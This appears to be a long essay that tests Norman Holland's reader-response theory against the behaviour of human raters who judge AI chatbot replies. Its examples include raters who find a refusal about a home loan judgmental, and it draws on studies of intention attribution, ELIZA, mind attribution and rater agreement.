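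A match like that could arise because believers adopt what they take to be God's opinions. National Geographic's *Creating God in one's own image* describes an experiment that tested this by having 59 people write and perform a speech about the death penalty that either agreed with their own beliefs or went against them. Their attitudes moved towards the speech, and their estimates of God's attitude shifted as well. Their estimates of other people's beliefs moved less consistently. According to the University of Chicago's announcement of the study (2009), God's presumed beliefs may still guide people who are unsure of their own.

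Raters can ask a chatbot what it meant, which they can't do with a god. But if they treat its attitude as something they can only guess at, those with firm views about borrowing should be the most likely to read the reply in terms of their own views. They could partly explain their reading ("that's what I'd mean if I said it") but would overestimate how many other raters would agree. They should react the same way whenever they would have answered differently from the model, and the reaction should weaken if they change their minds. For example, a rater who had just read about families losing their homes to cryptocurrency might stop finding this refusal judgmental.

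### Seeing an intention

The remaining possibility is that people are quick to see aims and attitudes. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, argued that we take every action to be intentional by default and have to work to see it as an accident. Participants read sentences such as "She broke the vase" and decided whether the action was on purpose or accidental. Half had 2.4 seconds per sentence and half had 5 seconds. For actions that are usually accidents, the hurried group chose "on purpose" 22% of the time and the other group 15%. In another study, when Rosset asked people to describe such events and did not mention accidents, they tended to describe the events as deliberate.

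Later tests have had mixed results. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, reported no effect of time pressure, and their participants were faster and more consistent when judging actions unintentional. Eisenkoeck (2019), in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*, repeated the experiment with 294 people and did find an effect (32% against 27%). She notes that Hughes and colleagues had a smaller sample, and that their hurried group did see more intention once they pooled both kinds of ambiguous sentence. But she excluded more people from her own hurried group for missing too many sentences, so those who remained may have been unusually quick. Other predictions from Rosset's theory failed in the same thesis. For example, age made no difference to how much intention people saw in a sample of 312 aged 12 to 67.

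Hurry probably makes people slightly more likely to see an action as intentional, by five to seven percentage points, but even hurried participants called most of these actions accidents.

A recent experiment fits the refusal case better because it varied what people could see. In *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues (2025) showed 42 people videos of a finger strapped to a button. The finger went down, and participants judged whether the person had pressed the button or a device had pulled the finger. In the first half of the session, they judged the movement intentional 72% of the time when the finger was bent, as it would be for pressing, and 25% of the time when it was straight. They also answered "intentional" faster than "unintentional" for the bent finger, and the reverse for the straight one. If people assumed intention by default,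 they should have answered "intentional" faster for both.

The researchers asked participants how they had decided. Those who mentioned the finger's posture saw intention in 74% of the bent-finger videos and 22% of the straight-finger ones. Those who didn't mention it still saw intention in 61% and 32%, respectively. So a cue can influence people who don't name it when they explain their answers.

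The equivalent of the bent finger in the refusal is probably the phrase "I'm not comfortable". On this account, any rater who has learned to associate the phrase with disapproval could complain, whatever their personality, and raters working quickly might do so slightly more often. Many, though perhaps not all, could point to the phrase if asked. The complaint should recur with other refusals that contain the phrase and mostly disappear if the reply said "I can't help with this loan" instead.

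In all these experiments, people judge only whether somebody did something on purpose, whereas the four raters disagree with the other six about which attitude the reply expresses. Two people can agree that a refusal is deliberate while one thinks it kind and the other contemptuous. Rosset's work gives us some reason to expect raters to look for an attitude, but very little reason to expect them to find a hostile one.

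### Why four raters might agree

Four of the ten raters left the same comment, so a shared cue is the first explanation to try. The alternatives require either a coincidence, such as all four happening to fear being judgmental, or a common event that caused this fear. But the other six raters read the same phrase and didn't complain, so the cue can't be the whole explanation.

Plausibly, "I'm not comfortable" suggests disapproval to every rater, but those who would have helped with the loan take it personally, while those who would have refused regard it as good manners. This explanation combines intention attribution and social projection, which both have experimental support, and requires nothing unconscious in the psychoanalytic sense. Defensive projection would be worth considering if a rater kept finding judgment in texts without the phrase, even when they agreed with the model's decision,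 and mainly after being criticized as harsh. Holland's account would require the rater's concern with judgment to persist without recent provocation and to appear in their comments on quite different kinds of text.

| Explanation | Who says "it's judging me" | Do they know why? | Does it recur on other texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive projection | Raters who fear that they are judgmental themselves | No; they blame the wording | Yes, on ambiguous texts while the fear is active, perhaps less after each complaint |
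| Holland's projection of fantasy | Raters for whom judgment or control is a lifelong concern, though not all of them | They can defend the interpretation but not trace its source | Yes, for years and in varying forms, sometimes as praise |
| Social projection | Raters who would have helped, or who would mean disapproval by the same words | Partly; they overestimate how many others agree | Yes, where they would have answered differently, until their own view changes |
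| Intention attribution from a cue | Anyone who associates the phrase with disapproval, slightly more often when hurried | Often, but some don't mention the cue | Yes, where the phrase appears |
| Differing taste (not projection) | Raters who dislike the style | They know what they dislike, but "judging" is a loose label for it | Yes, on anything in that style, including recipes |
| Correct inference (not projection) | Most careful readers | Yes; they can quote the judgment | Only where the text really does judge |

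## Whether Holland's account is true of readers

Premise 1 is that readers add something of their own to a text, and that what they add follows from a lasting personal pattern, the identity theme. Most of the critics who argued with Holland accepted some form of the first claim, so the dispute is mainly about the second.

### Whether the argument is circular

Holland concluded that Saul dealt with the world in terms of authority partly from how Saul talked about stories, then used this trait to explain how Saul talked about stories. This reasoning is partly circular, like deciding that a friend is nervous because of their jokes and then explaining the jokes by their nerves.

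A researcher could avoid this circle by working out a reader's theme from other material and then predicting what the reader will say about a new text. Holland could have used his personality tests for this, but he didn't build his portraits from them alone, so we can't tell how well the tests would have predicted his readers' responses.

The account is circular in another way, because Holland accepted that his own identity shaped any theme he found in Saul. Mailloux quotes Holland's answer to the charge of circularity: "it is not the argument which is circular—it is the human condition". Holland thought that nobody can separate reality from their own perception of it, so nobody can describe a person from a neutral standpoint.

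To deal with this, Holland distinguished a "primary identity" from an identity theme. A primary identity would be a sameness formed in infancy, before speech, that nobody could put into words. Holland wasn't certain that it existed. An identity theme is somebody else's hypothesis about the person's style, and Holland said that "there are definitely identity themes because I can formulate them."

That is true, but constellations exist in the same sense. Anyone can trace a bear in the stars, and a sailor can steer by it, but the bear doesn't hold the stars in place. Holland wants the theme to have a causal role that a constellation lacks. In *The Critical I*, Holland calls identity "a way to think about that person" and denies that it is something in them. He also holds that identity governs the feedback loops through which Ted, one of his film viewers, perceives a film. He says we can think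 of identity in both ways. But a description Holland wrote of Ted can only sum up what Ted tends to notice and can't make him notice anything.

Holland is therefore more consistent when he admits the interpreter's part, because he applies his theory to himself, but the admission weakens the theory as an explanation. This needn't be fatal. Two doctors with different stethoscopes can agree about a heart murmur, and we would have good reason to trust a portrait of Saul if several interpreters with very different personalities had arrived at it separately. Without that check, we are relying on the skill of one interpreter, and Holland could relate any five words of Shakespeare to a play's central theme. If his method always finds a theme, then finding one in Saul is only weak evidence that it is there.

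Holland can also revise a theme to fit surprises. If he thinks "That's not like Ted," he takes this to mean that he has a set of Ted-themes which he "must now modify to include this new and surprising act". This is a sensible way to get to know somebody, but it means that nothing Ted did could show that he has no theme.

Theory, as well as personality, shapes how someone interprets. Holland recalls that his psychoanalytic training convinced him of accounts of "the oral character, the anal character, and so on", each with its typical wishes and fears. He finds that two of his students worry about authority and two look for sources of strength, but some of this contrast may come from his training.

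### Readers who change their minds

Heinrich Henel of Yale raised a different objection in a letter to *PMLA* in 1976. He accepted that uncritical readers look for confirmation of themselves in a text, and that even professional critics may do so on a first reading. But he argued that people take a second look and correct their first reading through reflection, debate with other critics, and the evidence of the text.

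Henel's example was the critic Edmund Wilson, who first read Henry James's ghost story *The Turn of the Screw* in purely Freudian terms. Wilson greatly changed his interpretation after other critics objected that it didn't account for all the story's details. Henel argued that if interpretation is a function of identity, Wilson's reading couldn't have changed unless his identity had changed first, and by Holland's definition an identity theme doesn't change.

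In his reply, Holland complained that Henel had ignored the evidence from the studies of actual readers and the analysis of Robert Frost. He also denied that there was an "objective" reading for Wilson to move towards. Criticism can't be purely objective, he argued, because it needs a critic's mind, or purely subjective, because a perception is always of something. He added that if texts really regulated their readers, "we should see more unanimity than we do in, say, Shakespeare studies".

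None of this explains what happened to Wilson, but Holland could have given a better answer. A reading could depend on things besides the reader's identity, such as the text and what other people say about it, so it could change while the identity stayed the same. Holland's later feedback model has this form. In Wilson's case, the correction would have been a list of details he couldn't explain.

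This answers Henel's logical point but makes him mostly right about the practical one. On this account, the story's details and the other critics changed Wilson's mind, as Henel said. Identity might explain why Wilson started with Freud, but so could Freud's popularity among critics at the time.

By 1985 Holland had gone further. In *Literature, Psychoanalysis, and Reader Response*, he agreed with Alcorn and Bracher that literature can change a reader's rules of conduct and ultimate goals, though he had doubts about how this happens and whether anyone had shown it. A person whose goals can change through reading is doing more than replicating themselves, even if Holland would still have found the same underlying theme in them.

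### What readers share

Holland's remark about Shakespeare studies drew another letter, from Michael Boardman of Tulane University. At a convention in San Francisco in 1975, Holland had told an audience that he felt glad when Lear and Cordelia die at the end of *King Lear*, and explained that he had always resented weak father figures. The other audience members Boardman talked to all thought this was the most idiosyncratic interpretation of the play they had ever heard. He concluded that something in the play had kept them from reading it that way.

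Boardman distinguished the inferences a work requires from those it merely permits. Anyone who fails to see that Lear is more sinned against than sinning, or that his doom is inevitable, has misread the play, which permits feelings about weak fathers but does not require them.

Holland answered by quoting critics who reject the supposedly required inferences. A. C. Bradley thought the catastrophe did not seem at all inevitable. Clifford Leech called Lear's line about being more sinned against "self-pitying and self-righteous", and William Main also heard self-pity in it. These quotations defeat Boardman's examples, but they don't support Holland's theory very well, because Leech and Main agree with each other. Published critics are also a poor guide to how often readers disagree, because critics have little reason to publish readings that everyone already shares.

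Holland also pointed out that Boardman had misremembered the talk. Holland had confessed to a guilty satisfaction, but Boardman recalled him arguing for an interpretation. Holland took this as a small example of how people turn what they hear into something more familiar. The correction also suggests that the disagreement was limited. Everyone in the room knew that Lear and Cordelia die, and Holland differed from the others in how he felt about it.

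Mailloux finds that Holland's 1975 theory explains varied responses exceptionally well but has trouble explaining similar ones. If each reader shapes the text to fit their own identity theme, readers who agree must either have similar themes or happen to have used the same elements of the text. Several other critics took agreement among readers as their starting point.

Stanley Fish argued that readers belong to interpretive communities, whose members share strategies for making sense of texts. Members of a community may never have met, and one classroom can hold members of several communities. In Fish's later theory, no interpretation can be wholly private, because every strategy for making sense of a text is shared.

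Jonathan Culler gave a similar role to literary competence, an implicit knowledge of the conventions for reading literature. He observed that critics interpret William Blake's poem "London" in different ways but all assume it must form a unity. They then fill in that structure with different ideas.

Saul's comment on Faulkner's word "fathered" fits Culler's account. Saul supposed that one could bring in paternalism, which showed that he knew what a student of literature might do with the word, even though it had little effect on him. Sebastian's sexual reading may also come partly from convention, since Freudian critics had been finding sexual meanings in innocent-looking words for decades.

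David Bleich agreed with Holland that reading starts with the individual, but thought Holland conceded too much to objectivity. In Bleich's account, a reader first has a subjective response made up of perceptions, feelings and associations. The reader then tries to explain that response, and finally negotiates with other readers until the group accepts something as knowledge. Mailloux objects that a wish to agree explains why readers negotiate, but not how they could reach agreement if each of them has created a different text.

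Wolfgang Iser gave the text a larger role than Holland did. In Henry Fielding's *Tom Jones*, the benevolent Allworthy trusts the hypocrite Blifil. Fielding never states that Allworthy is naive, so readers must infer it by considering the two characters together. Iser called this conclusion a projection by the reader, although the text guides it. He thought reading fails when readers' projections "superimpose themselves unimpeded upon the text". So for Iser, many readers can project the same trait onto a character and be right.

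The theories differ most clearly over two readers with the same training but different personalities, and over a reader who takes up a new way of interpreting texts, as a student might on joining a department of Marxist critics.

| Theory | Same training, different personalities | A reader who takes up a new approach |
|---|---|---|
| Holland in 1975 | They differ, each in a characteristic way | The reading changes, but the old theme shows through |
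| Holland from 1985 | They agree on basic codes and perhaps on an approach, but differ in what matters to them | The approach changes and the theme does not |
| Bleich | They differ at first and may agree after discussion | The new group negotiates a different interpretation |
| Iser | They differ within a range that the text allows | The new reading should still fall within that range |
| Culler | They perform the same operations, sometimes with different results | The reading changes as the reader learns new conventions |
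| Fish | They agree as far as they share strategies | The reading changes with the strategies |

In Holland's film study, Agnes, Ted and Holland belonged to the same graduate programme and were about equally skilled at analysing films, yet Agnes and Ted contradicted each other over whether O was free to refuse. This counts against the view that training determines how people read. Fish could reply that one programme teaches several strategies, and that Agnes and Ted used different ones. But if any two people who disagree must belong to different communities, Fish's theory becomes as hard to refute as Holland's.

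Holland's later solution, which separates the codes of a whole culture from the canons of groups within it, has the same weakness. When he applies it to an audience, he infers the kind of rule from the responses. If everyone responds alike, he concludes that they must be using a code or their shared physiology, and if they differ, that canons must be involved. His distinction therefore doesn't predict which responses people will share.

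He also thinks that people can share a canon for different personal reasons. Many Americans would be outraged by *The Story of O* and would cite religious or family values, but he expects their deeper reasons to vary from person to person. Agreement between readers is therefore no evidence against identity themes. Disagreement is not much evidence for identity themes either, because the model also allows canons to cause it.

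### What the studies can show

Unlike Fish, Iser and Culler, Holland asked actual readers what they thought and published their words at length. Anyone can reread what Sebastian said about "fathered" and come to a different conclusion, which isn't possible with an imaginary reader.

Holland's studies weren't designed to separate readers' identities from other explanations for their responses. The main study had five volunteers and no comparison group. Holland knew who had made each comment when he connected the comments with personalities, and nobody tried to do this without knowing.

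Such a test would be fairly simple. One person would write a portrait of each student using only the personality tests and interviews about everyday life. Someone else would then read the five students' comments on Faulkner, with the names removed, and try to match each set to a portrait.

Someone who guessed which of five portraits belonged with which of five sets of comments would get one right on average. There are 120 ways to pair them, so a guesser would get all five right less than 1% of the time, but at least three right about 9% of the time (11 of the 120). Five readers are therefore too few unless the matching is perfect. Even a perfect score would show only that something recognisable carries over from a person's life to their reading, which might be vocabulary or education rather than an identity theme.

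The film study was even further from a blind test. The semester before, its three viewers and Kimberley McSherry, who interviewed them, had taken part in a seminar in which they "said a great many frank things" about themselves and one another. So Holland already knew a lot about Agnes and Ted when he read their transcripts, and this may well have helped him find the themes he found.

Holland knew his evidence was thin. Looking back over the cases in *The Critical I*, he wrote that "No one of them is as rigorous as a proper psychologist would like". He thought they might not need to be, because a huge body of experimental work on perception supported the rest of the model. That work does give his theory some support, because if perception involves testing guesses against the world, readers who bring different guesses to a story can come away with different interpretations. But the experiments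 he cites support only the part of the theory he shares with many psychologists, not the role of identity, which he says is his own contribution.

One case in that book also shows that projection may have little to do with personality. According to the Soviet director V. I. Pudovkin, he and Lev Kuleshov took close-ups of the actor Mosjukhin with no particular expression and joined them to three other shots: a plate of soup, a dead woman in a coffin and a little girl playing with a toy bear. The audience admired the actor's pensiveness over the soup, his sorrow for the woman and his happy smile at the child, although his face was the same every time.

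Holland calls this projection. People put an emotion onto the face and then imagined that they had read it there. He thinks they all saw the same thing because they used codes that link coffins with sorrow and soup with hunger. If he is right, people can all project the same attitude onto something that doesn't show it, without their identities making any visible difference.

The story is shaky evidence. Kuleshov remembered that only the experimenters ever watched the films, which would mean the effect wasn't tested on an outside audience. He also remembered the woman as half-naked on a sofa, whereas the story has her dead in a coffin. Holland himself doubts whether the experiment took place. But his explanation of it matters more for premise 1 than the experiment does, because it commits him to a kind of shared projection that his theory of identity doesn't explain.

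In an earlier study with more readers, the critic I. A. Richards gave advanced undergraduates at Cambridge in the 1920s one poem a week without the author's name, and asked them to write frankly what they thought of it. According to the profile *I. A. Richards, 1893–1979*, he had the poems typed uniformly and removed any anachronisms, so that students had only the words to go on. Their verdicts almost exactly reversed the usual ranking of the poets.

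The result suggests that a poet's reputation strongly influences whether people call a poem good. That is evidence against the idea that the words control the response, but it doesn't support Holland either. If each student had judged from a private theme, we would expect the verdicts to scatter, whereas a class can reverse a ranking only if many of its members lean the same way. Students who agree on a verdict can still interpret the poem differently, so the experiment is better evidence of what readers like than of what they think a poem means.

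When Alcorn and Bracher claimed that literature re-forms the self, Holland asked for tests "more systematic than the impressions of teachers or the credos of critics". He also warned that critics want reading to matter, and that this wish may influence their theories. His own work goes beyond the impressions of teachers, but one of his wishes may have influenced it too. In his reply to Boardman, he asked why a "forced, collective" response should count for more than a free and personal one. That's a reasonable question about what to value in literature, but it isn't evidence of how common personal responses are.

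### How much of premise 1 the argument about raters needs

A modest version of premise 1 survives these arguments. Readers mostly agree on what the words literally mean and what happens in a story. They also supply meanings and attitudes that the author hasn't stated, and some of these differ from person to person, even among people with similar training. Holland's transcripts are good evidence for this, but they don't establish that a single lifelong theme runs through everything a reader adds, or that somebody who knew the theme could predict that reader's next interpretation.

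The modest version is enough for most of the argument about raters. Under it, one rater can find contempt in a ten-word refusal while another finds respect. To expect the same rater to find contempt again next month, we would also have to assume that people have fairly stable tendencies, but these could be narrow. A rater might be touchy about refusals for years without this explaining their whole character.

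The claim about bias relies even less on Holland's account, because it depends on what raters have in common. Fish, Culler and Iser all offer reasons why strangers might read the same attitude into the same words.

The strong version matters only to someone who claims that Holland's theory in particular explains the bias. That person would have to connect what raters see in a response with who the raters are. Holland tried to make this connection for five students, using far richer material than a record of which reply a rater preferred. Showing only that raters read things into responses would not favor Holland's theory over those of his rivals, who also believed that readers do this.

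## Whether raters read AI responses as Holland's readers read stories

Holland's five students talked at length about stories by well-known authors. A rater reads two short replies, knows that a machine produced both, and clicks on one. Under premise 2, both are the same kind of reading, and under premise 3, raters find intentions in the replies and choose based on them. There is decent evidence that people find attitudes in machine text, and that their beliefs about the motive behind a text can change how they rate it. It is much harder to find evidence that they do this because of lasting patterns in their own personalities, as Holland described.

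### Finding a person in machine text

In December 1960 a German youth magazine printed a Christmas poem by "electronus". Theo Lutz had generated it on a mainframe, with a program that combined random words from a fixed vocabulary, but the magazine didn't mention this until the next issue. Bajohr (2024), in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, quotes readers' letters about the poem. One complained about such modern poets, and another was delighted to see something modern at last. A third didn't understand the poem but liked it, and had "the impression that there is something behind it". Only one reader recognised it as computer poetry.

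Bajohr concludes that readers assume by default that an unknown text "was written by a human who wants to say something". The letters fit this well. Nobody had meant anything by the poem, so whatever its readers found behind it must have come from them. But their disagreement looks more like a difference in taste than in identity, since the first two letter writers both took the author for a modern poet and disagreed about whether they wanted one.

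Bajohr also says that readers assume a human author only when nothing tells them otherwise, but raters know they are reading a machine's output. Bajohr expects that as machine text spreads, all readers will begin to doubt whether a person wrote what they are reading, and may eventually stop asking. So the electronus letters can't establish how someone reads a reply they know came from a chatbot.

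The classic evidence about people who know they are using a program comes from ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, titled a 1980 essay "Computer as Rorschach", after the test in which people reveal something of themselves by what they see in an inkblot. If the comparison is right, it fits Holland's theory well, because an inkblot has no attitude of its own to detect.

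But the impression that ELIZA was a person didn't last. Grand Text Auto (2008) points out that the freedom to type anything both creates the illusion of a complex mind and destroys it. If a user tells ELIZA that it is about to repeat their words as a question, it turns that sentence into a question. Turkle had noticed in 1984 that experience had the same effect. Raters get a lot of experience, and some do adversarial testing for a living, so we might expect them to see less of a person in a reply than a new user would. But current models can handle this kind of play, so experience with them may not have the same effect.

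Surveys give a rough idea of how much mind people attribute to current chatbots. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly). About 43% chose 1, and the other 57% allowed some possibility. In a July 2023 survey by Colombatto and Fleming, only a third ruled it out completely.

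Although 57% of participants allowed ChatGPT some consciousness, the median answer was 6, so many of them allowed very little. Participants also rated twenty mental capacities. They gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for those related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, but only 12 for those related to experience, such as guilt, admiration and resentment. Contempt wasn't on the list, but it surely belongs with resentment. Frequent chatbot use wasn't associated with calling ChatGPT conscious, but frequent use of "social AI", such as companion apps, was.

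People can react to a chatbot as if it had a mind without believing that it has one. A rater who sincerely believes that software can't resent or judge anyone may still find contempt in a curt refusal. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none. They did so most reliably when the system produced language and responded to what they had typed, as chatbots do.

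People also differ in what they react to. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that emotional expression and self-reflection in a chatbot's replies made it seem conscious more than apparent knowledge did. The same cue sometimes made the chatbot seem more conscious to one respondent and less conscious to another. This is probably the closest chatbot research has come to Holland's students' differing responses to the word "fathered". It suggests how "I can hear how worried you are about money" could sound caring to one rater and fake to another.

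The survey doesn't show where such differences come from. One respondent may have a deep personal concern with being understood, as Holland would expect, while another may have read that companies train chatbots to sound caring. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people generally see AI as unable to truly feel or care. Someone who firmly believes this has an ordinary reason to hear a chatbot's sympathy as insincere, and we can explain that reaction without knowing about their childhood.

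### Whether a supposed motive changes the rating

Premise 3 requires more than raters attributing an attitude to a reply, because a rater could find a reply contemptuous and still choose it for being correct. The cleanest way to test whether readers' beliefs about a text's source affect their ratings is to change those beliefs while keeping the text the same.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, compared replies from people and from an AI, and varied which source the recipients believed a reply came from. The AI's replies made recipients feel more heard, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled when the labels were accurate, and human and AI replies made people feel equally heard.

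*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a stricter version, in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers assigned the labels "human" and "AI" at random. Participants rated the replies labelled human as more empathetic. Because the labels were random, this difference must come from what participants believed about the source. Participants also rated "human" replies as less empathetic the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them. This is weaker evidence, because a participant who found a reply cold might have suspected AI for that reason.

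The experiment closest to "it's judging me" is in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. All participants discussed health-related conspiracy theories with the same language model, but some believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI found the discussion less neutral (d = −0.52, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations) and more threatening to their freedom (d = 0.26) and to their face, or social self-image (d = 0.24). If the scores followed a normal curve, the average person in the AI group found the discussion less neutral than about 70% of the other group did, and more threatening to their freedom than about 60% did. The conversations were live, so the two groups didn't read identical text, and people may well write differently to a machine.

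Some effects of a label don't involve attitudes. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers assuming that no human had been involved. That assumption is about how the headline was produced, and a headline has no obvious attitude towards its reader.

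These results give premise 3 limited support. Beliefs about who is behind a text, and probably about whether they care, can change how people rate the same words. But the experimenters supplied those beliefs without regard to anyone's personality. The results are also average shifts in one direction across hundreds of people, as we would expect if most people share a view of AI. Holland's theory would be relevant to how far, and in which direction, each person deviated from the average, which the averages don't show.

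There is a further problem in carrying the results over to raters, who normally know that both responses come from an AI. Suppose a rater's choice between the warm refusal (W) and the curt one (C) depends on how good each one is, q, and on how much the attitude the rater finds in it adds or subtracts, a:

P(W chosen) = σ((q_W + a_W) − (q_C + a_C))

A belief about the source affects the choice only if it changes one reply's score more than the other's. If knowing that an AI wrote the replies lowers both scores by half a point, the choice is unaffected. The effect could be unequal if a rater who thinks software can't care is put off by the sympathy in the warm reply but finds nothing similar to object to in the curt one. Finding an attitude in only one reply also affects the scores unequally. If the two are otherwise equal and the rater finds contempt in the curt reply, lowering its score by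 1 point, the probability of choosing the warm reply rises from 50% to 73%. If the rater instead finds respect there, raising its score by 1 point, the probability falls to 27%.

So the more relevant experiments vary the motive, not the source. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), people talked to the same mental health chatbot after being told that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who perceived a caring motive also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. However, this compares people by what they concluded about the chatbot, not just by what they were told. A participant who had a helpful conversation might have concluded from it that the chatbot cared.

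The participants also didn't believe everything the researchers told them. MIT News reports that most of those told the chatbot was caring believed this, but fewer than half of those told it was manipulative did. The doubters may already have thought well of chatbots, or they may have seen nothing manipulative in the replies. Either way, the participants weighed the supposed motive against their own judgment of the text.

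There is also direct evidence that attributing a mind to a chatbot needn't change what people choose. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them an answer supposedly from ChatGPT (actually from earlier participants) and let them change their own. When the advice contradicted them, people switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice, and if anything slightly less (r = −0.10). People who rated it as more intelligent did take more advice, while those who credited it with more emotion took less.

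This is a useful warning against relying on the reasons raters give, since the trust people reported did not match the trust they showed in their actions. But a question about the populations of Colombia and Germany leaves little room for care or contempt. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that attributed emotion may matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental health, which are closer to the case of the two refusals.

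The text itself still matters a great deal. *Third-party evaluators* reports four experiments in which 556 people read replies addressed to somebody else, much as many raters do. They preferred the AI's replies and found them more compassionate, even when they knew who had written each one. They could not have done so if prejudice against machines had dominated their judgment. *People choose to receive human empathy* found that people seeking empathy for themselves often choose a human, even though they rate the AI's empathy higher. But raters are choosing the better of two texts, which is a different decision from choosing a companion.

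### What raters are doing when they disagree

Instructions and quotas aren't the only reasons to doubt premise 2. In many comparisons, the main question is whether an answer is correct. The comparison itself may also produce an impression, as when a rater notices a refusal's curtness only because a longer refusal appears next to it.

Holland could reply that identity governs all perception, so raters would bring theirs to work under any quota. But this makes premise 2 true almost by definition and leaves open how much identity matters when a rater checks a date or compares two summaries. Holland's feedback model suggests that the amount should vary. A rater who guesses a date wrong can look it up and be corrected, but perhaps only the vendor's quality checks could correct a rater who hears contempt in a refusal, so that guess is more likely to stand. If raters read as Holland's students did,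 they should do so when comparing tone, advice and refusals, not when the comparison depends on facts.

The amount of disagreement between raters sets a rough upper limit on how much their personal differences can matter. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported that the raters who produced its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic reported that its researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. Both figures are old, and newer ones are scarce.

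We can't tell from an agreement rate alone why raters disagree. Suppose raters always agree when they pay attention, but each of them flips a coin on 32% of comparisons. Two raters then both pay attention on 46% of comparisons (0.68 × 0.68) and agree by chance on half of the rest, so they agree 73% of the time. Now suppose everyone always pays attention, but every comparison divides raters 84 to 16. Two raters agree if both are in the majority (0.84 × 0.84) or both are in the minority (0.16 × 0.16), which again gives 73%. Projection could explain the disagreement in the second case but not in the first, where all of it comes from coin flips.

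Separating such cases requires looking at the comparisons themselves. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Michael Zhang and colleagues used datasets in which several people had rated each pair of responses. They sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories in four groups: unclear tasks, response style, refusals, and errors. They concluded that most of the disagreement wasn't the random noise that standard reward-model training assumes. People often disagreed because the prompt allowed two sensible interpretations, or because one response was longer or laid out differently. In one category, both responses refuse, as in the example of the loan.

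Zhang and colleagues classified prompts and responses, so they were likely to find causes in the texts whether or not the raters' personalities mattered. The absence of personality from their ten categories is therefore weak evidence against Holland. Many disagreements do have ordinary explanations. If a prompt asks for "a short story about a dog" and one rater wants 200 words while another wants 2,000, it would be strange to look for an unconscious fantasy. But a category such as "Both responses refuse" identifies only the occasion for a disagreement. It doesn't explain why one rater preferred the curt refusal and another the warm one. Holland would have said the same about length or layout, which are things for a reader's defences to work on, like the double plots in *Hamlet*.

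That reply is fair, but Holland's defenders still have to prove their case. Raters disagree about refusals and style for reasons other than carelessness. However, nobody has shown that a rater's disagreements with others form a pattern across different kinds of response, or that such a pattern matches the rest of that person's life. Until somebody does, differing priorities explain the disagreement at least as well and require fewer assumptions.

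### When the reader has helped to write the text

Holland noticed a difference between stories and chatbots that is a bigger problem for premise 2 than quotas are. It came up in his 1994 essay on electronic texts, "Eliza Meets the Postmodern", and in the exchange with readers that followed in EJournal (1994).

For most of this exchange, Holland insisted that texts don't do anything. When the critic Terry Harpold suggested that digital texts might have some agency, Holland replied that there was no psychological evidence for it and that he had to be adamant. He kept rewriting other people's sentences to make the reader the subject. Doug Brent of the University of Calgary had written that hypertext "jams its instability up against our bifocals", and Holland changed this to say that we feel the instability in our bifocals. Similarly, he thought a critic who calls a poem Romantic because it praises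 the primitive should say "I call this poem Romantic" and add that it praises the primitive "as I read it".

Raters would also do well to present their judgments as their own readings. Instead of "The reply is contemptuous," a rater would write, "I call the reply contemptuous because, as I read it, it brushes the user off." Unlike a preference comparison, the longer sentence shows that a reader has made a judgment.

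But Holland made an exception for programs like ELIZA. In the essay's abstract, he says that with these programs "the text seems to answer back like another person", and that they allow endlessly variable input from the audience. Holland answered "Yes, precisely" when Brent wrote that some texts "require the reader to do all of the work" of constructing their meaning, while forms of artificial intelligence "really do participate in their own construction".

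By the end of the exchange Holland was more guarded, writing of such programs that "they evoke the illusion that they are doing something". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because a program that helps to construct a text is doing something. Perhaps he meant that the program changes the words on the screen, but the reader still supplies the sense that a person is speaking. He never says this, but it is the most sensible way to make the remarks consistent.

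It also fits what Holland had written ten years earlier, in a 1984 article on interactive fiction with Anthony Niesz. In a passage that Dominguez reproduces in *Interactivity*, Niesz and Holland observe that what an ELIZA user reads "depends on what that reader has already said". The content varies with whether she has a brother, whether she fears her father, and why she has come to the terminal.

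This undermines the reasoning behind Holland's comparison of how Sandra, Saul and Sebastian read "fathered", which depended on all three reading the same word. If they had talked to ELIZA instead, they would have read three different texts. Each might have found their own concerns in the conversation, and those concerns would actually have been there, because they had typed them in.

A rater who writes the prompt is in the same position. Suppose one rater asks for help with the loan by writing, "I know this sounds reckless, but I want to borrow against the house." Another writes, "Draft a plan for a loan of 80% of my home's value." The reply to the first rater begins, "You're right that this would be a reckless step," and that rater says they feel judged as reckless. The criticism is in the reply because the rater introduced it, but the complaint could be mistaken for projection, in which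 someone hears their own self-criticism in a neutral machine. ELIZA returned people's words by rearranging their grammar. A current model generates a reply to fit the whole prompt, so it can pick up the rater's worry, formality or opinions as well as their vocabulary.

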